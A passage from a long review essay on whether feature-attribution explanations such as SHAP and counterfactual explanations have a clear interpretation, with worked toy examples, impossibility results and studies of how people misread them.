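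About a third of the reasons participants gave for trusting one explanation over another concerned the method in general, such as its theory or how recent the paper was. Another third were that the explanation matched the participant's intuition, which is a poor reason if the purpose is to find out whether the model does something unexpected. When participants chose between two explanations that disagreed, they picked Kernel SHAP in 67% of the disagreements in which it appeared, and gradient × input in 7%.

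Fourteen participants had met such disagreements in their own work. Seven resolved them with personal rules of thumb, such as using a favourite method, and five had no way of resolving them. Only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful to the model. The paper's abstract and conclusion stress that practitioners have no principled approach, and the 86% it gives for this is 12 of these 14 people. The sample is small, but nobody in it reported choosing a method because it answered their question.

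*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) describes a way to train models so that different explanation methods agree about them. This could spare users some confusion, but it would not tell them what the scores mean, because two methods can agree on a ranking even when no one knows what the ranking measures.

### Statistics that Bordt and colleagues accept

Bordt and colleagues do think that some descriptions of a model have an interpretation, meaning that it is clear which questions people can and cannot answer with them. Error rates qualify because they measure how often the model is wrong, and fairness measures qualify because each compares groups of people in a stated way. They think that simple statistics which reduce a whole model to one number often have an interpretation.

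Bordt and colleagues accept counterfactual explanations and anchors as explanations of single predictions. A counterfactual explanation shows what would have to change for one person to get a different prediction, and applies only to that person. An anchor is a rule that is enough to determine the prediction in some region of the inputs. For example, a bank's model might reject nearly everyone who has less than $5,000 in the account and a missed payment, whatever their other features. Bordt and colleagues connect anchors to the idea that similar cases should get the same label.

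These methods also involve choices. The nearest input with a different result depends on how one measures distance, for instance on whether an extra $10,000 in the account is a bigger change than two more years in a job. But if the bank's software shows an applicant that a balance of $14,000 would have led to approval, anyone with access to the model can check this by entering $14,000. They can also test an anchor on a sample of applicants who fit the rule. The −0.22 on the doctor's screen has no such simple test, because it is an average over many hypothetical inputs and orders.

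### From disagreement to lack of meaning

Bordt and colleagues make a different argument against feature attribution. They note that all these methods are supposed to show which features are important for a prediction, but that they give very different answers. So, unlike the definitions of computability, which converged, the methods cannot all be exact versions of the same idea. Bordt and colleagues conclude that the link between the scores and the idea of importance is not clear enough to give the scores an interpretation.

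The first step is correct. If two methods give different scores, they do not measure the same thing. But one of them might still be the right way to define "importance", or each might be a good definition of a different idea. The mean and median income of the five households in the earlier example differ by $100,000, yet both have a meaning. Bordt and colleagues use the mean and the median as examples of useful statistics with well-understood limits.

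Fairness measures are an even closer parallel, because they also try to make one broad idea precise and often conflict. Suppose two groups have 100 loan applicants each, of whom 60 in the first group and 30 in the second would repay. A model that makes no mistakes approves exactly these people, so it is fair by the measure of equal error rates but not by that of equal approval rates. Bordt and colleagues say that fairness measures usually do have an interpretation, so by their own account disagreement is not enough to show that a family of statistics lacks one.

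There is also evidence that attribution methods disagree because they measure different things. In Krishna and colleagues' experiments with tabular data, the plain gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, as did gradient × input with integrated gradients, but methods from different pairs disagreed strongly. This is what we would expect if the first pair measures slopes and the second measures contributions to the output. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* (2020) makes a similar distinction between Shapley values, which average a feature's weight over a neighbourhood of the input, and the smallest sets of features that are sufficient for the prediction at the input itself. It treats both as valid, though they can give different answers for the same simple model.

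Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, applied this idea to eight methods, including all six in the disagreement study, and showed that each approximates the model with a linear one near the input. The methods differ in which altered inputs count as near, and in whether the linear model must match the original model's outputs or its slopes. The plain gradient, for example, uses only tiny changes to the input, while integrated gradients uses every point on the line from the baseline to the input.

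They also proved that no method can be best everywhere. However well a linear approximation fits in one neighbourhood, its largest error in some other neighbourhood is at least as big as the largest error of the best single linear model for all inputs. If the original model is linear, that error is zero and one explanation can be right everywhere. Otherwise, asking for the best explanation makes sense only after specifying which inputs one cares about.

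This gives each of the eight methods an exact question, but not always one that a person would ask. The plain gradient does well, because people do want to know what a small change would do. Kernel SHAP does worse. With four features, it gives a weight of 0.25 to each version of the input that keeps one or three features, and 0.125 to each version that keeps two. A version missing three features therefore counts as much as a version missing only one, which is an odd meaning of "near". The weights are chosen to reproduce Shapley's formula, so justifying them still requires explaining why that formula is the right one for predictions.

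Disagreement alone therefore does not show that feature attributions lack an interpretation. Critics must also show that nobody has connected each method to a question people ask, which is true of some methods and models but not others. The gradient has an interpretation for small changes, and interventional SHAP has one for additive models. For models with strong interactions, SHAP still has an exact definition, but its supporters have yet to name an ordinary question about a prediction that the average over all feature orders answers.

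## Which wrong readings of machine-learning explanations have been documented?

When nobody has said which ordinary question a score answers, users have to supply one. Bordt and colleagues write that people have often done this badly with explanation algorithms. The invalid readings they list include that a feature with a score of zero is irrelevant to the prediction, that explanations reliably expose a model's reliance on misleading patterns in its training data, and that explanations reveal causes in the real world.

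A proof or counterexample can show that such a conclusion does not follow from the score, even if nobody draws it. Only observation can show that people do, so the two kinds of evidence need separate treatment. Much of the research that Bordt and colleagues cite is about how explanations fail, not how people read them, and the doctor who misreads a SHAP value of −0.22 is hypothetical.

### One score for opposite behaviours

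Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that users can do no better than guessing when they use the sign of a feature's score to predict whether a slightly higher value of that feature would raise the model's output. The theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. It is linear if, roughly, its scores for a sum of simpler models are the sums of its scores for those models.

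A model with a single feature is enough to show the idea. Suppose that x takes the values 1 to 5 equally often, and consider two invented models:

| Value of x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output of model A | 0 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 0 |
| Output of model B | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Models A and B both have an average output of 2, and both output 4 when x is 3. Because x is the only feature, a complete method must give it a score of +2 in both models. But raising x from 3 to 4 increases model A's output to 5 and reduces model B's to 1. Someone who sees only the +2 cannot know whether raising x will increase or reduce the output. Adding the same terms for blood pressure and cholesterol to both models does not help, because x still has a SHAP value of +2 in each.

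"No better than guessing" means here that a rule's sensitivity and specificity add up to 1, as they would for someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin. The rule uses the scores to answer yes or no to the question "would a higher x raise the output?". Its sensitivity is the probability that it answers yes when the truth is yes, and its specificity is the probability that it answers no when the truth is no. A rule that always answers yes to a score of +2 is right about model A and wrong about model B. If it instead answers yes to that score 70% of the time, its sensitivity is 0.7 and its specificity is 0.3, and the two add up to 1 whatever the percentage. The hypothetical schizophrenia test in Cohen's example has a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.97, which add up to 1.92.

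These guarantees cover all the models a user might face, rather than an average over the models people actually train. The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to contain pairs like A and B, which includes neural networks but not linear models. In the toy model that adds 0.02 for every year of age, a user who knows that the average age is 54 can divide −0.22 by 43 − 54 to recover the 0.02 exactly. For cases between these extremes, the theorem doesn't establish how often the sign of a SHAP value would mislead someone in practice.

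The theorem also leaves some readings intact. In both models, it is correct to read +2 as meaning that the output is 2 above average. The plain gradient, which is not complete, is outside the theorem's scope and does describe the effect of a tiny change. Sarpong and Commey summarise the result as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but that is a different claim. SHAP satisfies both of the theorem's conditions, and satisfying them does not make its scores informative about the user's question.

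Anyone who can compute SHAP values can also run the model, so a simpler way to find out what happens at x = 4 is to enter 4. Bilodeau and colleagues point out that once the task is defined, running the model repeatedly can outperform many attribution methods that are more complex. This works best for narrow questions, because checking every combination of raising or not raising 30 features would take about a billion runs.

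A plot of many patients' SHAP values does not settle the question either. In the plot that Günther and colleagues describe, most patients of about 43 have SHAP values for age between roughly −0.3 and −0.1, and the values rise with age. But unless the model is additive, the SHAP values of other features can also depend on age. Suppose that between ages 43 and 53 the patient's value for age rises from −0.22 to 0, while the value for chest pain during exercise falls from 0.30 to 0.05. The predicted score then falls by 0.03, even though the plot for age slopes upwards.

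### High scores for features that change nothing

The two-feature example in the discussion of SHAP's formula had two decisive features that both scored zero. João Marques-Silva and colleagues have constructed models in which the ranking is upside down. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, review several of them. One has two features, each 0 or 1, and these outputs:

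| | x₂ = 0 | x₂ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ = 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| x₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |

For the input (1, 1), the output is 1. As long as x₁ is 1, the output stays at 1 whatever x₂ is, so x₁ alone determines the prediction. If all four inputs are equally common, the average output is 0.75. Learning only that x₁ is 1 raises the expected output to 1, and learning only that x₂ is 1 raises it to 1.25. So x₁ contributes +0.25 if it comes first and −0.25 if it comes second, which averages to zero. The contribution of x₂ is +0.5 if it comes first and zero if it comes second, which averages to 0.25. All the credit therefore goes to x₂, even though x₁ determines the prediction.

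In another of their examples, the only relevant feature of the three again scores zero, and the two irrelevant ones score 0.083 and −0.5. The same thing happens in their example of a model with continuous inputs and outputs, so the effect does not depend on the features being discrete.

Létoffé and colleagues call a feature relevant if it belongs to at least one of the smallest sets of features whose values guarantee the prediction, whatever the values of the other features. They call SHAP scores misleading when a relevant feature scores zero or an irrelevant one does not. Their examples therefore prove only that SHAP does not measure relevance in this sense, not that 0.25 is a wrong answer to every question. For someone who does not yet know x₁, learning that x₂ is 1 raises the expected output by 0.5. If x₁ changed to 0, the output would be 1.5 or −0.5 depending on x₂, which matters to a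 person who could change both.

People sometimes misread a score of zero as meaning that a feature made no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues quote a study of clinical trials that interpreted Shapley values near zero as no effect, though this one example doesn't establish how common the error is. Similarly, a zero score for a protected attribute such as sex or ethnicity does not show that a model is fair.

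### Corrected scores

Létoffé and colleagues keep Shapley's formula but replace the expected output v(S) with a simpler value:

v(S) = 1 if fixing the features in S guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise.

In the table above, x₁ alone guarantees the output of 1, so x₁ gets a score of 1 and x₂ gets 0. In the earlier model with outputs 3, 0, 0 and 1, neither feature alone guarantees the output but the two together do, so each gets 0.5 instead of zero. A feature gets a score of zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

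This is an improvement by the standard of Bordt and colleagues, because the score now measures something people ask about, namely how much a feature helped to settle the prediction. Averaging over all the orders still needs to be justified. The new scores are never negative and add up to 1 for every prediction, so they can no longer show whether a feature raised or lowered the risk, or by how much. When the output is a continuous number, somebody must also decide how large a change counts as a different prediction, and that choice can determine whether a feature is relevant.

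For complex models, checking every possible input to obtain a guarantee takes too long. nuSHAP, the software Létoffé and colleagues describe, therefore checks only a sample, which can be the model's training data. A "guarantee" then means only that the sample contained no counterexample. If only one patient in the sample has a cholesterol level of exactly 233.4, cholesterol alone automatically passes the test for that patient, because there is nobody to compare them with. Sundararajan and Najmi found a similar weakness in ordinary SHAP when it is computed directly from training data.

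In the experiments, nuSHAP instead used the altered inputs that SHAP generated. Létoffé and colleagues compared the top five features from each tool with a measure of overlap that runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to higher-ranked features. The average overlap was 0.84 for a simple model of the iris flower dataset, between 0.3 and 0.4 for logistic regression on the "adult" dataset, and 0.0 for a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. The two tools clearly measure different things, and for larger models their rankings differ substantially. The experiments included no users, so they do not establish which ranking a user would find more helpful. Létoffé and colleagues nevertheless argue that researchers should reassess the most significant conclusions of publications that rely on SHAP.

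### Features that carry the same information

*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) describes the theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues, in simple terms, as showing that a linear explanation cannot capture a function with many separate pieces, which is not very surprising. It also proves that such explanations can fail even for extremely simple functions, where the only complication is one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring the group instead of each member.

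*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) addresses the same problem for rankings of features. It proves, with a proof checked by computer in the language Lean, that when two features are nearly interchangeable, no ranking can be faithful to the model, stable across equally good models, and complete, meaning that it orders every pair of features. Suppose a hospital weighs patients in the morning and in the evening. The two weights are nearly identical, so training might produce one model that relies on the morning weight and another, equally accurate, that relies on the evening weight. A faithful ranking must put the morning weight higher for the first model and lower for the second, so a single ranking can't be faithful to both unless it leaves the two weights unordered.

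The Rashomon effect is the existence of many equally accurate models that use different features. A feature ranking can still be correct for one particular model. But if that model ranks a patient's morning weight above the evening weight, it is wrong to conclude that the morning weight matters more for the patient's health, because a slightly different training run could have reversed the order.

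### Heatmaps and hidden patterns

For images, explanation software usually displays feature attributions as a saliency map, a picture in which the pixels with the highest scores are highlighted. A map that highlights a bird's head and wings looks like evidence that the network has learned what a bird is. In 2018 Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this impression in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, one layer at a time, starting with the layer nearest the output. This destroys what the network learned, so a map that depends on that learning should change.

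The maps from the plain gradient and from Grad-CAM, a method that highlights regions of the image, changed. But guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM produced nearly the same picture after the upper layers were randomised. These two methods mostly traced edges in the image, which outline a bird whether or not the network can recognise one. In a second test, the researchers trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so there was no real connection to learn, and some methods again gave similar maps.

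Later work qualified this conclusion. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of the results came more from the choice of images and tasks than from the methods. In 2023 Alexander Binder and colleagues pointed out that randomising a network from the top down leaves much of the signal from its lower layers in place, so a good explanation might rightly stay similar. The test remains useful for catching methods that hardly depend on the trained model. Passing it is only weak evidence that a method is useful, because a map can change with the network without helping its user answer any question they have.

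Other experiments tested whether explanations can expose spurious correlations that an image classifier has learned, as many researchers had hoped. These are patterns that predict the label in the training data but have nothing to do with the subject, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. In a 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues put known faults into models and found that attribution methods could reveal reliance on a spurious background but could not conclusively identify mislabelled training examples.

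Their 2022 study used a more realistic task. They trained models that demonstrably relied on an artificial signal, then asked whether someone who did not know what to look for could find it from the explanations. The methods were ineffective for this, especially when the signal was something like a blurred background, which no highlighted region would make obvious. An inspector who sees nothing suspicious therefore can't conclude that the model is sound. Feature attributions also sometimes suggested that a model relied on the signal when it did not.

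These experiments used particular image models and planted faults from several years ago, so they do not show how much newer tools can find. They do show that a sensible-looking explanation was not a safe reason to trust those models.

### Watching people read explanations

In the 2020 study, participants also had to decide whether a classifier of dog breeds was ready for sale, based on its predictions and attribution maps. The maps were meant to help them identify defective models, but participants failed to do this from the maps and relied mainly on whether the predicted labels were correct. Relying on the labels was in a sense wiser, because wrong labels are direct evidence of a bad model and people who ignored the maps avoided misreading them.

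The best-known study of experts is *Interpreting Interpretability*, which Harmanpreet Kaur and colleagues published in 2020. They first watched 11 data scientists explore a dataset and a model with one of two tools, the SHAP software or a viewer for additive models. The researchers had planted common faults in the data, such as replacing the ages of some high earners with the average age, 38, as careless handling of missing values might do. An attentive user could have noticed traces of these faults in the tools' plots.

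Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists about the same kinds of plots, and showed some of them plots altered so that they no longer made sense. Few participants could accurately describe what the plots showed, and many trusted the tools too much. In the observed sessions, some people noticed something odd but explained it away.

This resembles the pattern in the p-value surveys, where people with training made confident mistakes. The misuse is hard to blame on SHAP's lack of an interpretation, because trained users also misused the plots from additive models, which do have a clear meaning.

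In *The Who in XAI*, Upol Ehsan and colleagues had participants watch robots carry out a task and explain themselves in different ways. One robot gave reasons in ordinary language, one only announced its actions, and one displayed numbers. The numbers were the robot's estimates of how good each action was, but participants were not told this. People with and without a background in AI both showed what the researchers call unwarranted faith in numbers, for different reasons. Those with a background tended to think the numbers would help diagnose faults, even when they could not make sense of them, while those without one tended to see numbers as a sign of intelligence.

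The robots' numbers were not feature attributions, so the study provides little evidence about SHAP in particular. But it is closely relevant to the general claim that people misread statistics without a stated meaning. Participants could have answered that the numbers were uninformative, but many saw value in them that nothing on the screen supported.

A study by Yueqing Xuan and colleagues distinguishes failing to understand an explanation from reading too much into it. Each of 200 online participants saw one type of explanation, such as feature importance, counterfactuals, a picture of the model's decision boundary or a description of the model itself. Some questions were about information in the explanation, while others were about things it did not specify, for which the correct answer was that one could not tell.

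People found feature importance and pictures of the decision boundary easy to understand, but they also drew unsupported conclusions from these explanations most often. Their confidence tracked their accuracy on what an explanation contained, but they were overconfident when they went beyond it. An explanation that feels clear may not show readers which conclusions it fails to support.

All of these studies put people in artificial situations, and the online participants faced no consequences for wrong answers. None of the studies measured how often doctors or loan officers misread SHAP values at work. But unlike the theorems, they provide evidence that both experts and lay people draw conclusions that an explanation does not support.

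### From scores to causes

The most consequential misreading is to mistake a feature that helps predict an outcome for a cause of it. *cc-Shapley* (2026) uses the example of diagnosing diabetes from blood sugar and carbohydrate intake. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 20% of patients have diabetes, that half of all patients have just eaten a large meal, and that the two are unrelated. Suppose also that blood sugar is high in everyone who has diabetes, has just eaten a large meal, or both.

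Among patients with high blood sugar, one in three has diabetes. If we also learn that a patient has just eaten, the probability falls back to 20%, because the meal already accounts for the reading. A perfect model predicts these probabilities. For a patient with high blood sugar and a recent meal, adding the meal to the prediction before blood sugar changes nothing, while adding it afterward lowers the probability by 13 percentage points. The meal's observational SHAP value is the average of the two, about −7 points. A reader could conclude that large meals protect against diabetes, although in this example they have no effect on it and both the model and the score are correct. Statisticians call a feature like the meal a suppressor, and the score alone does not distinguish it from a feature that protects people.

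*From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (Wang, Ragodos and colleagues, 2024) provides the best count of this kind of mistake, drawn from business research. It examined 181 papers that made substantive use of SHAP or LIME and found that 77 of them, about 42.5%, treated explanations of a model as evidence about the world that the data came from. Researchers read SHAP values as showing which smartphone features customers prefer, or what drives hotel guests' satisfaction. One paper recommended machine learning with SHAP as an alternative to ordinary linear regression. The practice was less common in leading journals, at 14–17%.

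Wang and colleagues counted claims about associations as well as causal claims, so the 42.5% is not a rate of causal misreading. One such association is that customers with certain characteristics are more likely to leave. That claim may well be true, and a researcher could check it by looking at the customers directly. These papers all skipped that check and relied on the model instead of the data.

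Wang and colleagues also tested how often this goes wrong, using simulated data in which they knew the true relationships. They checked whether SHAP and LIME recovered the direction of each feature's effect and the order of the features' importance. On average the results looked reasonable, but some were far off even when the model predicted accurately. When the model predicted poorly, the explanations were poor. Correlation between features caused the most error, while other kinds of complexity in the data mattered little in practice.

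So an author who reads SHAP values as facts about customers will often be right. But the reasoning is invalid, and a single set of SHAP values doesn't show when the conclusion is wrong. Wang and colleagues found that explanations are more likely to match the real relationships if several equally accurate models give similar ones. They recommend using SHAP to propose hypotheses and other methods to test them.

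Medical researchers use SHAP often, so there are many opportunities to misread it. *The application of explainable artificial intelligence XAI in electronic health record research* (Caterson, 2024) reviewed 76 papers that applied explainable AI to patient records, and 63 of them used SHAP. *CLE-SH* (2024) reports that a search of the medical database PubMed found 38 papers combining SHAP with machine learning in the first week of April 2024, a rate of about 2,000 a year.

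The evidence on how researchers read the SHAP values in these papers consists of expert judgments and individual cases, not counts. *Machine Learning Is Not Just for Prediction*, an overview for medical researchers, warns that readers often take important features for causes of disease, and that authors may describe them that way without noticing. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* adds that research on lifestyle and cancer has not yet dealt with the problem systematically. The misreading matters in practice because patients can change their exercise and diet, but changing a habit will not help if the model gave it a high score only because it accompanies some inherited risk.

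Some papers describe model explanations in causal language, while others warn against reading them causally. *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters* says that an earlier SHAP analysis revealed a "dose-effect relationship" between heavy metals and heart disease. In ordinary medical usage, that term means that more exposure produces more disease, which a SHAP plot cannot establish. *Development and validation of a LASSO-selected machine learning prediction pipeline*, a study of calcium deposits in the heart's arteries, ranks age, sex, high blood pressure, pulse and fatty liver disease as its top five features. It states that the ranking does not show causal effects and repeats the warning under the plot, where a hurried reader is most likely to see it.

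Abeln, Moons and van Smeden (2025) argue that many people in healthcare would find only a causal explanation relevant, and that explanation methods often cannot provide one. Cohen gave a similar explanation for why researchers misread p-values. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models* argues that causal interpretation is hard to avoid and can do harm in two ways. A doctor may trust a model too much because its explanation confirms what they already believed, or reject a good model because a feature's score seems medically wrong. The meal with a negative score for diabetes could easily provoke the second reaction.

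Medical researchers were confusing prediction with causation long before SHAP. *Conflation of prediction and causality in the TB literature* describes the problem in tuberculosis research, where the same data and regression methods can be used for either prediction or causal inference. *Covariate selection strategies and estimands* examined 66 articles that analysed risk factors for disease, and 59 of them used the term "risk factor" in the text. Many journals discourage causal language in studies without random assignment, so authors usually avoid the word "cause". Some still discussed their risk factors as targets for treatment, which makes sense only if the factors are causes.

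Researchers also misread regression coefficients as causal effects, even though a coefficient has a much clearer definition than a SHAP value. Showing that SHAP makes this error more common would require counting the causal claims in regression papers and SHAP papers on similar questions and data.

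## Does the history of tests and intervals support the conclusion about explanations?

Bordt and colleagues predict that people will often misread the outputs of explanation algorithms, and they blame this largely on the lack of an interpretation. The history of p-values and confidence intervals is good evidence for the prediction but much weaker evidence for the cause they propose.

### From the easier case to the harder one

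Trained people misread the p-value even though it has an exact definition. A SHAP value has a more complicated formula, and for most models nobody has said which ordinary question it answers. That makes it harder to interpret, so we should expect people to misread it at least as often.

The history of tests and intervals makes it reasonable to infer that explanations are misread too, because the likely causes of error apply to both. Doctors who look at a SHAP value want to know something about their patient, just as researchers who look at a p-value want to know something about their hypothesis. A student who misreads a p-value can look up the definition or be corrected by a teacher, but doctors have no defined interpretation of a SHAP value to check their reading against.

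A simple formula shows what the inference takes for granted. Suppose that a share w of readers feel drawn to some wrong reading, and that knowing the right one stops a share s of them. The share who misread the number is then

w × (1 − s).

In an invented example, 80% of readers are drawn to a wrong reading of the p-value and the definition stops a quarter of them, so 60% misread it. If a SHAP value has no right reading that could stop anyone, then s, the share stopped, is zero, and the error rate is w, the share drawn to a wrong reading. People will then misread SHAP values more often than p-values if w for SHAP values is above 60%.

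So the inference still holds if SHAP values are somewhat less tempting than p-values, but not if much less. They could be much less tempting, because a p-value of 0.01 looks like a 1% chance of something, whereas a SHAP value of −0.22 may seem meaningless to a busy doctor. The participants who saw value in a robot's unexplained numbers were less cautious than that, but nobody has measured w for SHAP values in a clinic.

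### Is the missing interpretation to blame?

The main objection is that p-values have a definition. Their history shows that a definition is not enough to prevent errors, but not that the lack of one causes them. To find out whether a definition helps, we would need to compare how often people misread p-values with how often they misread statistics that have no definition.

The history may even count against defining an interpretation as a remedy. One explanation for the high error rates among statistics teachers is that knowing the definition stops few people from misreading a statistic (s is small). If so, giving SHAP values an interpretation would not prevent many errors either. Bordt and colleagues cite the record of misread p-values in a paper that calls for clearer interpretations, but someone could cite the same record to argue that interpretations do little good.

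The first of two good replies is a point of logic. Someone who sees a p-value can read it correctly, misread it or ignore it. If a score can't be used to answer any ordinary question about the model, nobody can read it correctly, and any practical conclusion drawn from the score alone is invalid. This would be true even if nobody had ever misread a p-value. But the argument applies to fewer cases than it seems to, because SHAP values do have some correct readings, such as the comparison with the average prediction. Doctors might also learn from experience what a score is good for, as they do with a biomarker.

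The second reply is that a textbook definition gives weak protection against misreading, and a statement next to the number may work better. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) tested a chatbot that detects when an explanation can't answer a user's question, tells the user why, and supplies another explanation that can. In an online study with 316 people, the chatbot made participants significantly better at recognising conclusions that an explanation did not support. The study covered SHAP scores and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, which show how a prediction changes when one feature varies and the others stay fixed.

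The chatbot gave additional explanations and also stated limits, so the online study alone does not show which of the two helped. In earlier interviews, the same researchers gave the additional explanations without any statement of limits, and many misunderstandings remained. The statement therefore probably helped. If so, s can be larger than the history of p-values suggests.

### The loan applicant's plan

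Counterfactual explanations provide another test of whether the lack of an interpretation causes errors, since they have one according to Bordt and colleagues. If a missing interpretation were the main cause of errors, people should rarely misread counterfactuals. The question has some practical importance because several hundred algorithms now generate them, according to *Imaginative Thought*, a 2026 review.

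Günther and colleagues give the example of a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year and has $4,000 in her account. A bank refuses her a loan and advises her to raise her balance to $14,000. She plans to increase her income to $55,000, save $5,000 a year and apply again at 34.

The counterfactual explanation is a fact about a single point. The model would approve a 32-year-old who earns $50,000 and has $14,000. When the applicant returns, she will be a 34-year-old who earns $55,000, and the explanation does not cover that person. Her plan depends on two assumptions:

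1. **Monotonicity:** if $14,000 is enough, then more money is also enough, and a higher income does no harm.
2. **Stability of the counterfactual:** the advice still holds when other features change, for example when she is two years older.

She may also assume that similar applicants would need a similar change, which Günther and colleagues call stability around the input. An invented model shows how the first two assumptions can fail:

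| Age | Income | Balance | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | $50,000 | $4,000 | Refused |
| 32 | $50,000 | $14,000 | Approved |
| 32 | $50,000 | $17,000 | Refused |
| 34 | $55,000 | $14,000 | Refused |

The bank's explanation is correct for this model, because the second row is true. But the bank would refuse the applicant if she saved too much or if she carried out her plan exactly. Few banks would choose such a model on purpose, but a random forest, a common model that combines many decision trees, can have boundaries this irregular. Günther and colleagues plot one in which working more hours than the counterfactual specifies turns an approval back into a refusal. An applicant cannot tell whether her bank's model is like this.

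In the example, the bank adds to the problem by telling her that the software refused the loan "because" her balance is too low. Other changes, such as a slightly higher income, might also have led to approval, in which case the low balance is only one of several possible reasons.

Günther and colleagues also state the second assumption mathematically. Let f(x) be the model's score for an applicant x, and let t be the score needed for approval. A counterfactual x_C is stable if there are limits l and u, one pair for each feature, such that

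l < x_C < u, and f(x) ≥ t for every x between l and u.

In other words, the model approves everyone in some box around the counterfactual. They prove that a counterfactual with neither such a box nor a similar one around the original applicant is, in a precise sense, uninformative about the model's behaviour. Even if a box exists, it may be too small to be useful to the applicant, who needs one that includes an age of 34 and an income of $55,000.

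The counterfactual therefore shows what would have changed this decision, but the applicant wants to know what to do over the next two years and can't work that out from the counterfactual without more information about the model.

### What people read into counterfactuals

The loan applicant is hypothetical, but Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine real people, none trained in machine learning, about explanations of one applicant's credit score. The participants saw SHAP scores, a counterfactual and ICE curves, one at a time. They answered the same four questions about each, although no explanation contained enough information to answer all four.

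All nine understood that the counterfactual contained a set of changes that had to be made together. But seven also concluded that the features in that set had been the most important for the original score. This does not follow, since a feature can appear in the smallest change because it is easy to move across the threshold, even if another feature did more to lower the score. Four also inferred from the direction of a suggested change whether the current value had helped or hurt.

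In the researchers' table of answers, two of the questions about SHAP scores had no valid answer, and participants drew an unsupported conclusion in 7 of 18 cases (39%). They did so in 12 of 27 cases (44%) for the counterfactual and 15 of 18 (83%) for ICE curves. The study had nine participants and asked different questions about each method, so these figures can't rank the methods. But they give no sign that having a defined interpretation protected the counterfactual from being misread, and participants over-read ICE curves the most, even though these also have a simple definition.

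*Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023), a study of 200 people, comes closest to a direct comparison. When a statement claimed that the two features listed in a counterfactual were the most important, which the counterfactual does not show, 39% correctly answered that they could not tell. This was significantly better than the results for feature importance, a picture of the decision boundary or the model itself. But random guessing among "true", "false" and "cannot tell" would be right 33% of the time.

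The better result for counterfactuals fits the view that an interpretation helps, but it could have other causes. Participants judged different statements for each type of explanation, and some statements may have been harder than others. The feature importance scores ranked the features of simple, transparent models. They were not SHAP values, and arguably had a clear meaning themselves. People also tended to over-read the explanations they found easy, so counterfactuals may have done better because they were harder to understand. Only 53% correctly judged a statement about what the counterfactual showed, compared with 68% for feature importance. Since most participants knew little or nothing about machine learning, this result also casts doubt on the claim by Bordt and colleagues that counterfactuals need no specialised knowledge.

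### From the model to the world

A counterfactual can also change what people believe about the world outside the model. Tešić and Hahn (2022), in *Can counterfactual explanations of AI systems’ predictions skew lay users’ causal intuitions*, asked 93 people to advise a friend, Tom, who wanted a higher salary. Participants considered nine factors, including an advanced degree, expensive haircuts and an office plant. One group heard nothing about AI. A second learned that an AI system used these factors and predicted that Tom earned less than £30,000. A third also received a counterfactual for each factor, such as that the system would have predicted at least £30,000 if Tom had owned an office plant.

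Participants rated from 0 to 100 how strongly they expected people with, say, an office plant to earn more, and how strongly they would recommend that Tom get one to try to raise his salary. The counterfactuals raised the recommendations compared with both other groups, but did not significantly raise the expectations compared with the group that saw only the prediction. This suggests that participants had begun to treat the factor as a cause of a high salary, not just a sign of one.

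The effect was small, accounting for about 3% of the variation in the answers. It appeared mainly for factors that people don't normally consider causes of a high salary, since recommendations for an advanced degree were already high. Tešić and Hahn found the effect again in a second experiment with 271 people. They also gave some participants a note explaining that AI systems learn correlations, which need not be causes. With the note, people who saw counterfactuals gave recommendations no higher than those who saw only the prediction.

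A recommendation measures a causal belief only indirectly. Someone might suggest an office plant just in case it helps, because plants are cheap. Participants may also have taken nine encouraging sentences in a row as a hint about the expected answer. Because no group saw SHAP values, we can't tell from these experiments whether counterfactuals mislead people about causes more or less than feature attributions do.

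Like p-values, the counterfactuals in these experiments had a clear meaning (they described the AI system), and people still drew conclusions from them that did not follow. This strengthens the prediction that people will misread explanations, because the evidence comes from explanations themselves rather than an analogy with statistics. But it also makes it less likely that the lack of an interpretation causes most of the errors. The best evidence that a stated meaning helps comes from Tešić and Hahn's note and the chatbot, not from the history of p-values. A direct test would be to show two groups the same SHAP values, tell only one group which conclusions the values support, and count each group's mistakes.

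### Should explanations resemble human reasons?

Some researchers reject the comparison with statistics. The main alternative view that Bordt and colleagues discuss is that software should explain its decisions much as a person would, for instance by naming the factors that mattered, so that users could understand a model as they understand a colleague. Bordt and colleagues think this view has encouraged researchers to pursue very broad goals, such as trust, that no single statistic is likely to capture. They consider the similarity between human and algorithmic explanations superficial, but they agree with supporters of the view that researchers should start from the questions people ask.

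An important point in the view's favour is that people bring their habits of explanation with them whatever the software provides. Psychologists have found that people often use counterfactuals to express causes. In an example that Tešić and Hahn recount, a runner loses a race after taking a painkiller that causes fatigue. People blame the painkiller more if another one without this side effect was available, because they can then imagine the runner taking it and doing better. A counterfactual explanation feels natural, but people may also take it as a statement about causes, as the advice to Tom shows.

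Evidence about how far explanations should imitate people is limited. Bramley, Lucas and Albrecht, who studied how people explain the behaviour of self-driving cars, note a lack of experiments on how ideas from cognitive science can improve explanations. They distinguish explanations by mechanism (for example, the car stopped because its sensors detected an obstacle), by purpose (it stopped to let someone cross) and by counterfactual (it would have kept going had the road been clear). Explanation by purpose is often the most natural for a human driver, but it is unclear what it would mean for a model that scores loan applications.

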